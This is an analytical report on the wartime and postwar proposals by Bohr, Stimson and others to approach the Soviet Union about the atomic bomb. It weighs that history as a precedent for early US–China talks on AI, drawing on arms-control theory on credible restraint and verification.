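# Early engagement with a rival before a decisive technology matures: the 1944–45 atomic precedent in US–China AI diplomacy

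## What approaches to Moscow about the atomic bomb were proposed in 1944 and 1945?

In 1944 and 1945 a handful of scientists and officials in Britain and the United States proposed that their governments approach the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb, either before using it or soon afterwards. Some writers on AI governance now treat these proposals as a precedent for early engagement with China. They argue that the United States should open talks about AI before the technology is mature, deployed or built into either side's military plans. Much of the later argument depends on what each of the 1940s proposers wanted to tell Moscow.

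Britain and the United States were secretly building the bomb together while the Soviet Union was their ally against Germany. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two governments promised not to share information about the bomb with any other country without each other's consent, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. A wartime approach to Moscow therefore needed the approval of both President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill.

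An approach to Moscow could disclose very little or a great deal. At a minimum, it could tell Moscow that the bomb existed, or soon would, without revealing how to make it. It could also offer to exchange research on nuclear fission, which physicists everywhere already knew in outline. Sharing the weapon itself would mean handing over bomb designs, the industrial methods for making uranium-235 and plutonium, or finished bombs. Several proposals went as far as sharing the science, usually under conditions, but none offered bomb designs as an opening move. All of them aimed for international control, the 1940s term for placing atomic energy under binding international rules or an international body.

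### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, learned in London how far the atomic project had advanced, and joined it as a member of the British team. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) uses British archives to show that senior officials supported his approaches to Churchill and Roosevelt, which historians have often described as a lone campaign. The most important of these officials was Sir John Anderson, Chancellor of the Exchequer and head of the British atomic project, who had done postgraduate work on the chemistry of uranium. Bohr first set out his ideas in a letter to Anderson of 16 February 1944, writing that the problem had been continually on his mind since Anderson raised it with him.

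Anderson first approached Churchill, in a memorandum of 21 March 1944. He argued that in the long run the only alternatives were international control or an arms race with the Soviets. He asked Churchill to brief the War Cabinet and the Chiefs of Staff and to have the Foreign Secretary organise a study. He also cautiously suggested that Britain and the United States might invite the Russians "in the near future" to help shape a control scheme. Churchill refused without much explanation, and refused again in April. Anderson and his colleagues then hoped that Bohr's scientific prestige might persuade him.

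Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb existed before they used it. Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, gives two reasons: keeping the secret until the end of the war would destroy the Soviets' trust, and telling them early would make it possible to negotiate about control afterwards. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in a 1964 lecture, printed in Meade's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023), that Bohr felt sure that, as things stood, the alliance would not outlast the war.

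Bohr set out his reasoning in two memoranda, of July 1944 and March 1945, which he quoted at length in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He argued that the Anglo-American lead was temporary because researchers kept finding easier ways to produce the materials and stronger effects from them. In his view, customary safeguards would not stop other countries from preparing such weapons in secret. Only unusual openness about science, industry and military preparations could do that, and no state would accept such openness unless every partner was guaranteed common security in return. Timing mattered because an offer made before the weapon was finished could be taken as friendly advice, whereas one made after rival preparations were well advanced might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion".

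Bohr thought the first conversation needed to disclose very little. According to the March 1945 memorandum, governments would only have to ask what attitude each would take if the prospects opened up by physics, already common knowledge in outline, were realised on a scale that called for exceptional action. Later, everyone would have to allow full access to scientific information and international supervision of every major technical enterprise, including military ones. Bohr came to call this an "open world".

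Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Churchill spent much of the half-hour talking to Lord Cherwell, his scientific adviser, about other things. When Bohr asked if he could at least send a letter, Churchill replied that he would be honoured to receive one, "but not about politics". According to Hymans, Bohr said afterwards that Churchill had scolded him and Cherwell "like two schoolboys". The *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), dated 22 May, mostly describes the project. It ends with a message Bohr had received through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt, that the President saw both grave dangers and unique opportunities in the bomb and hoped to work out with Churchill how to handle it. The letter contains no explicit proposal to approach Moscow.

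Bohr's meeting with Roosevelt on 26 August 1944 seemed to go far better, and he left believing that the President sympathised and would take the matter up with Churchill. Four weeks later, Roosevelt sounded cooler. Vannevar Bush, who directed the American government's wartime research, noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that Roosevelt said he had listened to Bohr "for a short time" and worried about whether Bohr could be trusted. By then Roosevelt had sided with Churchill, so his remarks are weak evidence of what he thought in August. The memo also shows that Bush understood Bohr's ideas to include using the bomb as a threat against Germany and keeping the peace through joint British and American control, which is close to the opposite of what Bohr had written.

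In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the bomb project, which the British code-named Tube Alloys, secret. Their memorandum, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" with a view to an international agreement on the bomb's control and use. It said that the two countries might, "after mature consideration", use the bomb against Japan, and that they would continue to collaborate after the war. It also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Two days later Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

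In lectures that The New York Review of Books published, Oppenheimer said Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to speak privately to Stalin, with any public explanation to follow only if they reached some agreement. He complained that Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood this as a proposal to inform the world and rejected it. Bohr's memoranda support Oppenheimer's account, since they discuss consultation between allied governments throughout. But misunderstanding may not fully explain the leaders' response. Hymans suspects that Churchill knew who had been promoting Bohr and singled Bohr out as a warning to Anderson and the others, who did stop pressing the case for some months.

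### From Hyde Park to Potsdam

Roosevelt showed the Hyde Park paper to none of his advisers, but Bush guessed its general content from that September conversation. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) of 25 September, he feared that an Anglo-American monopoly would drive Russia into a secret effort of its own and perhaps to a clash "say 20 years from now". Bush and James Conant, the chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, then drafted an alternative for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They estimated that the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years, and proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation whose inspectors would have unimpeded access to laboratories, factories and military sites everywhere. According to the Department of Energy history, neither Bush nor Stimson ever sent the proposal to Roosevelt.

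By June 1945 Roosevelt was dead, Harry Truman was president, and the first test was weeks away. A panel of four physicists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, advised the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to consider atomic policy. Their paper of 16 June, printed in Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, recommended that before using the bomb, the United States tell Russia, France and China that it had made considerable progress on atomic weapons and would welcome suggestions about cooperation. This recommendation did not include sharing the science. The panel also did not oppose the bombing, as it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

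On 21 June the committee accepted part of this, recommending that Truman tell the Soviets that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan. It added that he might suggest later talks on making the weapon "an aid to peace". This changed earlier advice. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Truman and Stimson had agreed on 6 June that the President should stall if the Soviets brought up atomic weapons, and that the United States might later win concessions in exchange for technical information.

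Truman, Churchill and Stalin met at Potsdam in the second half of July 1945. The first test succeeded on 16 July, and Stimson, after seeing Soviet rule firsthand, wrote a paper urging Truman to go slowly. But Stimson's diary, quoted in the State Department's *Editor's Note*, records that the inner group agreed unanimously on 22 July that they should tell the Russians "at least that we were working on that subject" and meant to use the bomb if it worked. Oppenheimer later recalled that Churchill opposed saying anything, but the diary, written at the time, describes Churchill as no longer worried about telling the Russians and rather inclined to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations.

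On 24 July, at the close of a session, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and said that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not call it atomic or propose talks. Stalin, who knew of the project through espionage, answered that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. The Department of Energy history calls this the minimum necessary to warn the Soviets. Oppenheimer said it "was carrying casualness rather far". Truman's notice was vaguer than the one recommended in June and left out the invitation. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

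### Stimson's memorandum of 11 September 1945

Five weeks after Hiroshima, and close to retirement, Stimson changed the position he had taken at Potsdam. He gave Truman a covering letter and a paper, the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), which is the most useful document for later advocates of early engagement. It argues for approaching Moscow and outlines an offer.

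In the covering letter, Stimson explained why he had changed his mind. In July he had doubted that the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state. He still thought the Soviet attitude towards individual liberty had to change, but he had concluded that the United States could not use the bomb to force that change, because Moscow would resent the demand so much that change would become less likely. He thought reform would come slowly and that Washington should not wait for it.

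In the memorandum, Stimson then considered what the Soviets would do if nobody approached them. Britain was already a partner in the bomb, so unless Washington and London invited the Soviets in, an Anglo-American bloc would face Moscow with a weapon that Moscow lacked. He thought the likely result was a "secret armament race of a rather desperate character", and that there was evidence it might already have begun. Even if they were approached, he expected the Soviets to have the bomb in four to twenty years, and the exact date mattered less to him than whether they would be "willing and cooperative partners" by then.

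Stimson then compared two risks. If Washington approached Moscow now, it would be gambling on Soviet good faith, and the Soviets might start producing bombs a little sooner. If it delayed and went on negotiating about other matters with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more distrustful and work harder on their own weapon, and a later agreement would be harder to reach and less likely to last. Stimson judged delay the greater risk. His best-known sentence, "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him", lay behind this comparison. He presented it as the chief lesson of a long life and offered no evidence about Stalin in particular. A reader could doubt the maxim and still accept his argument about incentives, that exclusion would speed up the Soviet programme.

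He also argued that ordinary diplomacy would not work, because the bomb was the first step in a new human control over nature and too dangerous to treat like earlier weapons. If it had been just one more weapon, he wrote, states could have kept their secrets, sought superiority and relied on mutual caution, as they had with poison gas.

Stimson recommended what is known as the direct approach, in which the United States would discuss the matter with Britain and then make its own proposal to Moscow. He called this "the most important point in the program". He expected the Soviets to take an American proposal seriously because the United States had built and used the weapon. He thought a conference that included many small countries would produce loose debate and that Moscow would pay it little attention. He also thought the offer should not follow a series of open or veiled threats in the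 peace negotiations. France and China could join once the three wartime powers had agreed, and the arrangement could then become part of the United Nations. He was less exact about timing than his argument seems to require, saying that the approach should come as soon as "our immediate political considerations make it appropriate".

As for terms, he sketched what the United States might offer and what it would want back:

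- It would stop improving and manufacturing the bomb as a weapon, provided that Britain and the Soviet Union did the same.
- It would impound the bombs it already had, provided that all three governments agreed never to use one in war unless all three consented.
- It might also agree with both countries to share the benefits of future work on atomic energy for commercial or humanitarian purposes.

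The terms were all tentative (Stimson introduced each with "might"), and the memorandum included no way to check that the Soviets had stopped work. Its main offer was American restraint in exchange for Soviet restraint, along with a share in peaceful uses. None of the terms would have given Moscow a bomb or the instructions for making one, but it was easy to read Stimson's wording that way. He wrote of "sharing the atomic bomb with Russia" in the covering letter and of inviting the Soviets "into the partnership" in the memorandum.

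### The cabinet debate and Stimson's opponents

Truman put the subject to the cabinet on 21 September 1945. The minutes, in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945*, briefly summarize each speaker's position. Stimson opened by separating the scientific side of atomic energy from the industrial side, and said that the United States had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, replied that if the country gave away this information, it should, to be consistent, give away information on every other weapon, and that it might receive nothing in return. He recalled how the United States had scrapped warships after the previous war and then slept until Pearl Harbor. Tom Clark, the Attorney General, wanted to "carry a big stick", and Clinton Anderson, the Agriculture Secretary, wanted to keep the secret.

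Truman interrupted to say that they were considering exchanging only scientific knowledge and were "not contemplating giving away industrial knowledge". Later in the meeting he added that relations with Russia were improving and that a lasting peace needed mutual trust. Six of those present simply agreed with Stimson, including Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson at the War Department. Julius Krug, head of the War Production Board, also agreed but wanted to wait six months before deciding, and two others sided with Krug. Henry Wallace, the Commerce Secretary, said that nobody could restrain science.

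More of the cabinet supported Stimson than opposed him, but it is hard to say what they were supporting. The minutes contain nothing about halting production, impounding the existing bombs, or approaching Moscow before the United Nations. The cabinet argued about whether to share information, although Stimson's central recommendation was about who should approach whom, and how. His opening remarks about the secret probably helped steer the meeting toward the question of sharing.

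A *New York Times* despatch the following day, preserved in Papers Past's *Atomic Bomb Secret*, added to the confusion. It described a plan by Wallace to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia and did not mention Stimson's proposal. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, wrote in his diary that Wallace was wholeheartedly in favour of giving the Russians the bomb. When the diary was published years later, Wallace called the statement a lie, according to Time's *Historical Notes*. The cabinet minutes do not record him taking that position.

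Truman asked those present for their views in writing, and Stimson's supporters were clearer in their memoranda. Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, repeated Stimson's terms and endorsed them. He relied mainly on the advice of the scientists, industrialists and officers who had built the bomb. They believed Russia could make one without help in four to twenty years, so policy had to start from the fact that the monopoly would end. Patterson also pointed out that Stimson's recommendations did not include revealing the secret procedures for producing atomic weapons to Russia or anyone else. Acheson wanted to go further on science. According to an archive summary of his memorandum, *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he proposed a gradual exchange of scientific information and a mutual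 renunciation of further weapons development, with inspection. But he too advised that the first approach should disclose nothing substantial beyond what was already public.

Forrestal had reserved his position at the meeting. In his memorandum, summarised under *Pages 67-68* of the same file, he urged Truman to bide his time or, failing that, to take the question to the UN Security Council, either of which would have set aside the direct approach to Moscow. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), he asked on 10 October whether the United States was going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

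James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, was at least as serious an obstacle, because any approach to Moscow would normally go through his department. He told the same meeting that he had begged Stimson not to recommend international consultation, and that the country should first see whether it could "work out a decent peace". In a discussion later in October, recorded by the State Department, he raised the question of inspection, which Stimson's paper had left open. He said that cooperation depended on free inspection at all times, and that American representatives could hardly get around even in Romania and Bulgaria, let alone the Soviet Union. Truman asked Congress on 3 October to consider atomic policy, including discussions with other countries, but he never put Stimson's three-power proposal to Stalin.

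In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada agreed to seek international control through the United Nations, which created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the commission with a plan that drew on the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and it failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

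## How does the argument get from 1945 to AI?

Bohr and Stimson were writing about one weapon and one rival. To get from their proposals to AI talks with China, an advocate has to draw some general claims from the 1940s and then show that they hold for AI. In full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A leader has something to offer its rival while it is ahead.
2. Telling the rival early builds trust, which a fait accompli destroys.
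3. Positions harden once the technology enters military plans.
4. The lead will not last.
5. AI today resembles the bomb before 1945 in these respects.

Therefore, the United States should open serious talks about AI with China now, before the technology matures.

The first four premises are general, but the evidence for them comes from the history of the bomb. The fifth makes four claims about AI, one for each earlier premise. Someone could accept all the history and still reject one of these claims. For example, they might agree that Washington had something valuable to offer Moscow in 1945 but doubt that it has anything comparable to offer Beijing.

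The historical evidence is also uneven. The Soviet test of 1949 settled the fourth premise in the bomb's case. The second and third are harder to establish because they depend on what would have happened if the United States had approached the Soviet Union early. Neither Roosevelt nor Truman did, so nobody knows how much trust that would have built. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the early attempts to control atomic energy, suggests that secrecy may have added to the distrust between Washington and Moscow. But it also describes quarrels over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and Truman's decision to cancel wartime aid to the Soviet Union. Early notice of the bomb would not have settled any of those. Trust may be just as slow to build today. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*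 (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences can almost always find something that fits their existing suspicions.

The third premise has better support. After the United States demobilised, its army was too small to defend Europe against a Soviet invasion, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that many officials came to see the bomb as necessary for deterrence. Lamberth and Scharre argue more generally, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, that states may find it easier to ban weapons their militaries do not yet rely on. States have agreed such bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space. But early negotiators have to guess how a technology will develop. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, and Germany then released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Governments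 that are unsure how useful a technology will be may also prefer to keep the option of using it.

None of the five premises covers the risks of approaching a rival. In the 1940s, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, talks could have weakened whatever diplomatic leverage the bomb gave Washington, and could have revealed how few bombs it had (around seven at the end of 1946) or its secret effort to corner the world's high-grade uranium. They also cite the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thinks Truman lost bargaining advantage by committing the United States to international control in late 1945 before getting anything in return. Stimson weighed the risks of an approach against those of delay, and a modern advocate needs to do the same for AI.

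### Offering knowledge and offering restraint

The first premise is ambiguous because the leader (the side that is ahead) could offer its rival several different things in return for restraint. Bush and Conant wanted to exchange scientific information. Stimson mainly offered to stop making bombs if the Soviets stopped too. A simple example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters.

Suppose the leader offers research that would help its rival catch up. To the rival, the offer is worth the number of months it saves times the value of a month. If the research halves the time the rival needs to catch up and each month is worth $1 billion, the offer is worth $12 billion to a rival 24 months behind, $2 billion to one 4 months behind, and nothing to one that has already caught up.

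Now suppose the leader offers to hold back from something dangerous if its rival does the same. Both sides face a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the rival $1,000 billion, and mutual restraint would cut that chance to 3%. Multiplying the reduction of 2 percentage points by the $1,000 billion loss makes the offer worth $20 billion to the rival. It is worth the same whether the rival is 24 months behind or 4, because the calculation does not depend on the size of the lead.

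Real cases would be more complicated. A month might become more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, and at $6 billion a month the 2-month offer would be worth $12 billion again. The rival would also have to subtract whatever it gave up through restraint. And if it thought the leader had only a one-in-four chance of keeping its word, and expected no benefit otherwise, the $20 billion would fall to $5 billion.

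The argument for early engagement therefore has two versions. In the knowledge version, the United States should talk to China soon because it has knowledge to trade that will lose its value as China catches up. In the restraint version, the two countries should talk because they share a danger that both can reduce. Its urgency comes from the second and third premises, about trust and hardening positions. Evidence that the American lead is short would therefore weaken the knowledge version but not the restraint version.

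A short lead might even help the version of the argument that seeks mutual restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the superpowers could have found a symmetric bargain more easily if they had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces. If rivals do bargain best as equals, that weakens the case for early engagement, because the best time to negotiate restraint might be after the follower has caught up, unless positions have hardened too much by then.

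### The commitment problem

An offer of restraint achieves little if the rival does not believe it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A deal that benefits both sides today can still fail if one side will later be able to gain by breaking it and the other foresees this.

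According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, began with a survey of Soviet resources and did not require the United States to reveal anything comparable at that stage. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, so it could learn what it wanted and then walk away. Henry Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their technical progress and of their uranium and thorium. Washington was asking to see both before it decided whether to go on playing. Stimson's simultaneous halt would have been more even, but would still have left the United States with impounded bombs and the knowledge of how to make more.

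For AI, Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is a different promise from Stimson's, since it concerns how the leader would use its advantage rather than whether it would stop building. They describe two difficulties:

- **Power shift:** A penalty that would deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it far stronger. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained, wait until it had a decisive lead, and then break its promise.
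- **Type shift:** The officials who make a promise may leave office or change their minds, so even a sincere promise may not bind the government that has to keep it.

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is very hard to achieve if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain such power. It becomes easier if rivals doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would abuse one. It is also easier if they expect the lead to be temporary, since a promise of restraint then has to hold only until they catch up. So a longer lead makes an offer of knowledge more valuable but a promise of restraint harder to believe.

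### The transparency–security trade-off

The obvious remedy for mistrust is inspection. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why it often fails. In their model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. The first state will resist the temptation to arm in secret if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the gain from cheating. Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, W is what the state can expect once it has the weapon, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of the work. The left-hand side is what the state risks losing. S is the most the other side can offer it for complying, τ is the chance that monitoring exposes work that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the future. Better monitoring raises τ and makes cheating less attractive, so a deal needs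 some minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. They find that it is stricter for weapons that a state can build quickly or that would greatly shift the balance of power.

There is also a maximum level of monitoring, because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may learn where a country's bases are, how strong its other forces are, and how to attack them. If they learn enough, the inspecting state will do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. When the minimum level of monitoring is higher than this maximum, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides, so a deal with inspections is impossible. This problem is called the transparency–security trade-off.

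In this model, the temptation to cheat cannot prevent a deal by itself. If inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always agree on enough monitoring. But inspectors also learn other things, and a deal can fail because of another commitment problem: the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections in the 1990s, even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, because it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections, but failed to limit armies and air forces.

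Zaidi and Dafoe think the trade-off was severe in 1945 and 1946 as well. They find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Inspectors could have located Soviet atomic facilities for a preventive attack, and their presence could have weakened the regime at home. The lack of inspection in Stimson's memorandum is therefore a serious gap. Adding inspectors might have satisfied Byrnes, but it would have made the offer much less attractive to Stalin.

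The trade-off may be worse for AI. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces. But the same AI systems can serve both businesses and armies, so checking how a country uses them could require access to its algorithms, training data and deployment plans. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and suggest that states should instead agree on ways to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

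Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) considers a narrower case, in which the United States and China must declare any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models). Inspectors checking such a run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Better analytical tools would help them both catch violations and extract secrets from the same data. Daley adds that a leader expecting a durable and decisive advantage would have no reason to join.

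Baker (2023) is more hopeful, arguing in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements could fall to levels that states managed in nuclear arms control. This preparation includes developing ways to check how chips are used without exposing private information, and setting up an incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also says that checks that protect confidentiality may be more feasible for large-scale AI than for other technologies. If such methods work, they would ease the trade-off, because inspectors would learn less that they could exploit. But Daley considers it conjecture that these methods would hold up against a determined state.

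The trade-off applies to agreements that restrict what each side may do, so it does not rule out a first conversation as limited as the one Bohr wanted.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the atomic bomb as a case study because people recognised its power as soon as it became public, many thought it threatened human survival, and countries competed over it while the science was still developing quickly. They also list eleven ways it is a poor analogy for AI. The last column below gives this report's inferences from their list about what each difference means for early engagement.

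| | The bomb in the 1940s | AI | Consequence for early engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector | States funded and controlled the work | Companies do most of the work | Washington must bind companies to keep a promise |
| Secrecy | Closely guarded, though the basic science was known | More public and international | The leader has less knowledge to offer |
| Economic impact and spread | Unclear economic value and few sites | Major economic value and lower barriers to entry | Restraint costs more and involves more parties |
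| Visibility of risks | Easy to understand | Accident risks are subtler and depend more on theory | Rivals may disagree about the shared danger |
| Difficulty of safety | Accidents are probably easier to manage | Complex, adaptive systems are harder to manage | There may be more shared risk to reduce |
| Verification | Tests and deployments are easier to detect | Development is harder to observe | Restraint is harder to check |
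| Strategic value | Levels off once a state can retaliate after an attack | No obvious limit | The leader may give up more by stopping |
| Political moment | End of a catastrophic war | No equivalent | Radical proposals may get less support |
| Example of harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Possibly none before negotiations | Weakens the comparison with Stimson more than with Bohr |
| Relations between powers | Wartime allies, but with more directly opposed interests | Less directly opposed interests | A bargain may be easier |
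| Mutual knowledge | Less | More | A bargain may be easier |

The last two of these differences favour early talks, although Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 judgement about relations between the powers may no longer hold. In 2025 Mueller described "intense rivalry and animosity" between Beijing and Washington, but warned against assuming that it would last. The greater difficulty of making AI safe also supports the restraint version, provided that both governments recognise the danger.

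The role of companies and the lack of an obvious limit to AI's strategic value are more troublesome. In 1945 Truman could have ordered the government's bomb factories to stop. An American president who promised restraint in AI would have to make private companies comply, and Beijing might not accept their independence as an excuse if they didn't. Patell and Guest cite research that found that Chinese military researchers reacting to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains little from building more, so it can agree to stop. But if each improvement in AI continues to bring a military advantage, stopping will always mean giving up the next one.

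An advocate could reply that no historical analogy is exact, but this one can still be useful. Hatz (2025) makes this defense in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds three uses for the analogy that do not require the technologies to be closely similar. It supplies concepts for thinking about strategic competition, such as deterrence. It also offers examples of what may fail, such as the Baruch Plan, which some researchers read as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's advantage. Finally, it makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once put forward equally radical ones.

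The third use does help the case for early engagement. Bohr and Stimson took their proposals to national leaders, which shows that a responsible official could consider approaching a rival. The first use also helps, because the commitment problem and the transparency–security trade-off apply to both technologies, so an advocate can see what an offer would have to overcome.

But the five-premise argument relies on history for more than this, because it uses the 1940s as evidence that an early offer to China would work better than a late one. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly from one field to the other would require close similarity. Predicting how a rival will respond also requires similarity, in whatever would produce the response. AI has to resemble the bomb in what the leader can offer, how trust forms, when positions harden and how long the lead lasts, though not in every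 way. The early approach also cannot serve as a warning, as the Baruch Plan does, because no government tried it.

An advocate could instead drop the fifth premise and argue for the other four directly, using evidence about AI and US–China relations. Bohr and Stimson would then illustrate the argument without being evidence for it, and the differences in the table would matter much less. The advocate would still have to show that Washington has something Beijing wants and that Beijing would believe the offer.

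## Who has urged early US–China AI talks since 2023, and what do they take from 1945?

Most advocates who have publicly urged the United States to talk to China about AI since 2023 make little use of Bohr or Stimson. None of the calls below rests on the approaches to Moscow proposed in 1944 and 1945. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote one of the two that mention Stimson and co-wrote the other. The rest rely on arms control from later in the Cold War, on the Baruch Plan of 1946, or on a danger that the advocates think needs no precedent. The five-premise argument is therefore a composite. Advocates use several of its premises, but none of these calls contains the whole argument.

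Scholars who have studied the early atomic years for lessons about AI have mostly asked questions other than when to approach a rival. Zaidi and Dafoe summarise Bohr's proposals of July 1944 and the Bush–Conant memorandum as part of a study of international control. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2022 work Hatz reviews, drew a lesson about the timing of research from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord expects key ideas about AI to leak even under strict security, leaving rival teams close behind, so he thinks researchers should not put off safety work until powerful AI is nearly ready.

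### Stimson in Kissinger and Allison's proposal

In October 2023, Graham Allison and former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) that President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discuss AI face to face. They suggested a private meeting around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each leader would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from creating dangers abroad. A group of American and Chinese scientists, modeled on Track 2 talks (unofficial talks between experts or former officials), would then inform later rounds. Kissinger and Allison wanted formal negotiations to follow among the countries with advanced AI, leading to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

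Kissinger and Allison gave two reasons to hurry. The first was that only the United States and China had the talent, institutions and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, so the two had a narrow window in which to set limits. The second was that AI was moving too fast for the decades that arms control had taken, and restraints had to come before AI "is built into the security structure of each society". They explained this phrase as the point when machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts then expected within five years. Their deadline was therefore closer to a loss of human control than to the point when a technology enters military plans and the two governments' positions harden.

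They write that in the months after Hiroshima, Stimson proposed sharing the American monopoly with Stalin and Churchill in a great-power "condominium", that Truman set up a committee under Acheson to pursue the idea, and that Baruch took the resulting plan to the United Nations, where the Soviet delegate rejected it. "Condominium" fairly describes one of Stimson's terms, the promise that nobody would use the bomb in war unless all three governments agreed. It leaves out his main offer, a mutual halt in production, and the fact that nobody would have received a bomb.

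The sequence is more misleading than the word. Truman never put Stimson's proposal to Stalin, and the plan that failed in 1946 was a different one, presented in the kind of large forum Stimson had advised against. A reader could easily conclude from the sequence that Washington tried Stimson's idea and Moscow turned it down.

Kissinger and Allison do not claim that the United States missed a chance in 1945, and parts of their argument suggest it hardly had one. They compare three proposals for AI with nuclear-era plans that failed: Elon Musk's six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's global governing body. They say all three would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and that no great power has ever given up a technology it feared a competitor might use against its survival. If that rule is reliable, it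 also counts against Stimson's offer, which would have required Stalin to stop work on a weapon the United States had already used.

Allison returned to Stimson in 2024 in *The National Insecurity of AI*, written after a workshop on AI and national security. He calls Stimson one of the toughest and savviest statesmen in American history and repeats that Stimson wanted to share the atomic monopoly. Allison mainly wants to put today's confusion in perspective. He writes that strategists do not know what to do about AI, but that their predecessors were just as confused about the bomb. Stimson's example shows that a hard-headed official could consider a radical idea, though Allison does not argue that the idea would have worked.

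### Evidence from later in the Cold War

Allison uses what the superpowers did once both had the bomb to answer the many American strategists who consider talks with Beijing futile. In his account, each superpower would have most liked to be the only nuclear power, then one of two, then one of several. Once the American monopoly ended, both had a reason to keep the bomb from everyone else, and they cooperated to limit its spread.

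In 1945 the United States had its first choice in this ranking, so the shared interest Allison describes did not yet exist. His reasoning may fit AI better than it fits Stimson's situation, because the United States and China both already build advanced models.

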